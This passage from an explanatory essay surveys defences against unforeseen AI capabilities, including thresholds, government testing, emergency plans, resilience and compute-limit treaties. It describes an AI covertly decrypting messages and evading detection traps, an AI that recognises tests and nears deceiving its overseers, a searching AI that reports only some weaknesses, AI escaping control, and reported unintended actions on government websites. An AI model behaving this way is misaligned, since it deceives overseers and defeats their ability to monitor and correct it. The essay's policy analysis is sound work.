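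Using the method might not leave a trace either. If the AI decrypted messages it had already copied, nothing would change on the victim's computer. A forged signature does leave a file behind, and investigators exposed Flame's forgery by examining such a file. But an AI that had recovered the secret key could produce a signature indistinguishable from a genuine one. The key's owner would discover the forgery only by checking the signed file against a reliable list of everything they had signed.

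Defenders can set a trap by encrypting a false message, for example about an unguarded account, and watching whether anyone acts on it. A reaction would be strong evidence that someone had read the message, because hardly anyone could learn about the account another way. An AI that kept reading messages without reacting would go undetected, so a lack of reaction would provide little reassurance.

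A country that relied on warning alone would be badly exposed to a code-breaking method like this, even if its inspectors were excellent.

### Thresholds, tests and emergency plans

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger protections. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections as a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model had passed that threshold. This was sensible, since a company can relax protections later but cannot take back help it has already given to a weapon-maker. The case also showed that developers can have trouble measuring even an ability they have defined in advance, and they will not have a threshold for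 one that nobody has thought of.

According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its framework. It has also begun to publish separate reports on its models' behaviour more often, which is an improvement if research speeds up.

Governments test models too, but they depend largely on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, objected that Britain could not lead on AI security without testing such models before release. A day after the Financial Times story, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR, according to Infosecurity Magazine. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude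 AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in October the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on American government websites.

Emergency plans matter because a correct warning can still reach people who do not know what to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a scenario in which a company's AI makes its research ten times faster. The AI can tell when people are testing it and is close to being able to deceive its overseers. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to call. The company keeps using the system because it fears a less careful competitor will overtake it.

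Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with staff who would understand such a call, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at American nuclear plants. They also want the government to hold drills and decide in advance which events would trigger an emergency plan. These measures are cheap compared with most defence spending, and would have been useful in several of the 2026 incidents. But employees and inspectors can report only what they notice. If the AI's own developers couldn't understand its work, an inspector probably couldn't either.

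Generous and colleagues propose giving the government its own AI. No theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover on a supercomputer, so they think the only way to find out is to try. The government could use its AI to find weaknesses in its own ciphers and aircraft and repair them before an adversary attacked. This is persuasive when the adversary is another country with similar AI, but less so when it is a more capable AI or the AI doing the search. The searching AI might report only some of the weaknesses it finds. The search would also create dangerous knowledge that someone could steal.

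### The case for resilience

Resilience means limiting the damage from a capability the defender did not foresee. Finkel recommended it for armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it over attempts to restrict who has AI. Hospitals can keep copies of their records offline, power companies can train staff to run equipment by hand, and governments can store protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. None of these precautions requires predicting the AI's method. Many would also help against criminals, floods or an ordinary epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat never came.

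An organisation can protect a message with two ciphers based on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. The real risk is higher because an AI that found a powerful general method might break both at once, but it can't exceed the 5 per cent risk of relying on one cipher.

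Generous and colleagues point out that governments have often been unwilling to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Military equipment takes a long time to change. The United States began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even small changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons so that no single discovery could disable them all, but admit that this could set off an arms race.

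A resilient society, like Finkel's flexible armies, still has to survive the first attack. It could recover from a stolen database, or from a broken cipher if a replacement was ready, but perhaps not from a new disease that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, or from several attacks at once. An intelligent adversary would also look for whatever the defender had left unprotected.

### The case for limits set in advance

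If nobody could recover from some attacks, a defender has to prevent the capability to carry them out or keep it out of an AI's reach. Supporters of early limits argue that waiting for proof of the danger would be dangerous, because the proof might be an attack of this kind. They also expect companies and governments to find it harder to stop once a system makes money or gives them a military advantage.

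*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require officials to approve and monitor training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations to train R1. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. They would also restrict some research into better AI algorithms.

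The proposal would let people keep the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At half its maximum speed, an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach the amount of computation at which training needs approval, and about four years to reach the amount at which it is banned. Someone could cheat by using many small groups of chips, but would have to connect them and keep them all hidden.

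These rules do not require anyone to predict what a superior adversary would invent, but they are better at preventing the creation of a more capable AI than at controlling one that already exists. Sixteen chips might be enough to run an existing model on a code-breaking search. The limits would also weaken as researchers found better algorithms, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today.

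Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, expose some secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, and that it could give authoritarian governments new means of control. They also accept that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and that governments do not yet have the will to sign. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these harms. People who consider the danger much smaller can reasonably reply that the treaty might delay new medicines for decades because of a false alarm. Better monitoring will not easily settle this disagreement, because a successful ban would prevent the evidence that could show who was right.

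Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could enforce limits by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to give the rival dominance or to escape its control. They believe this deterrent already exists, because data centres are fairly easy to attack. The threat might make governments more cautious, but an AI that had already escaped might not be deterred. It also requires a government to judge correctly what a rival is doing inside a data centre. American analysts misjudged aluminium tubes that they had in their possession, and a similar mistake about a data centre could start a war over an AI that was not dangerous.
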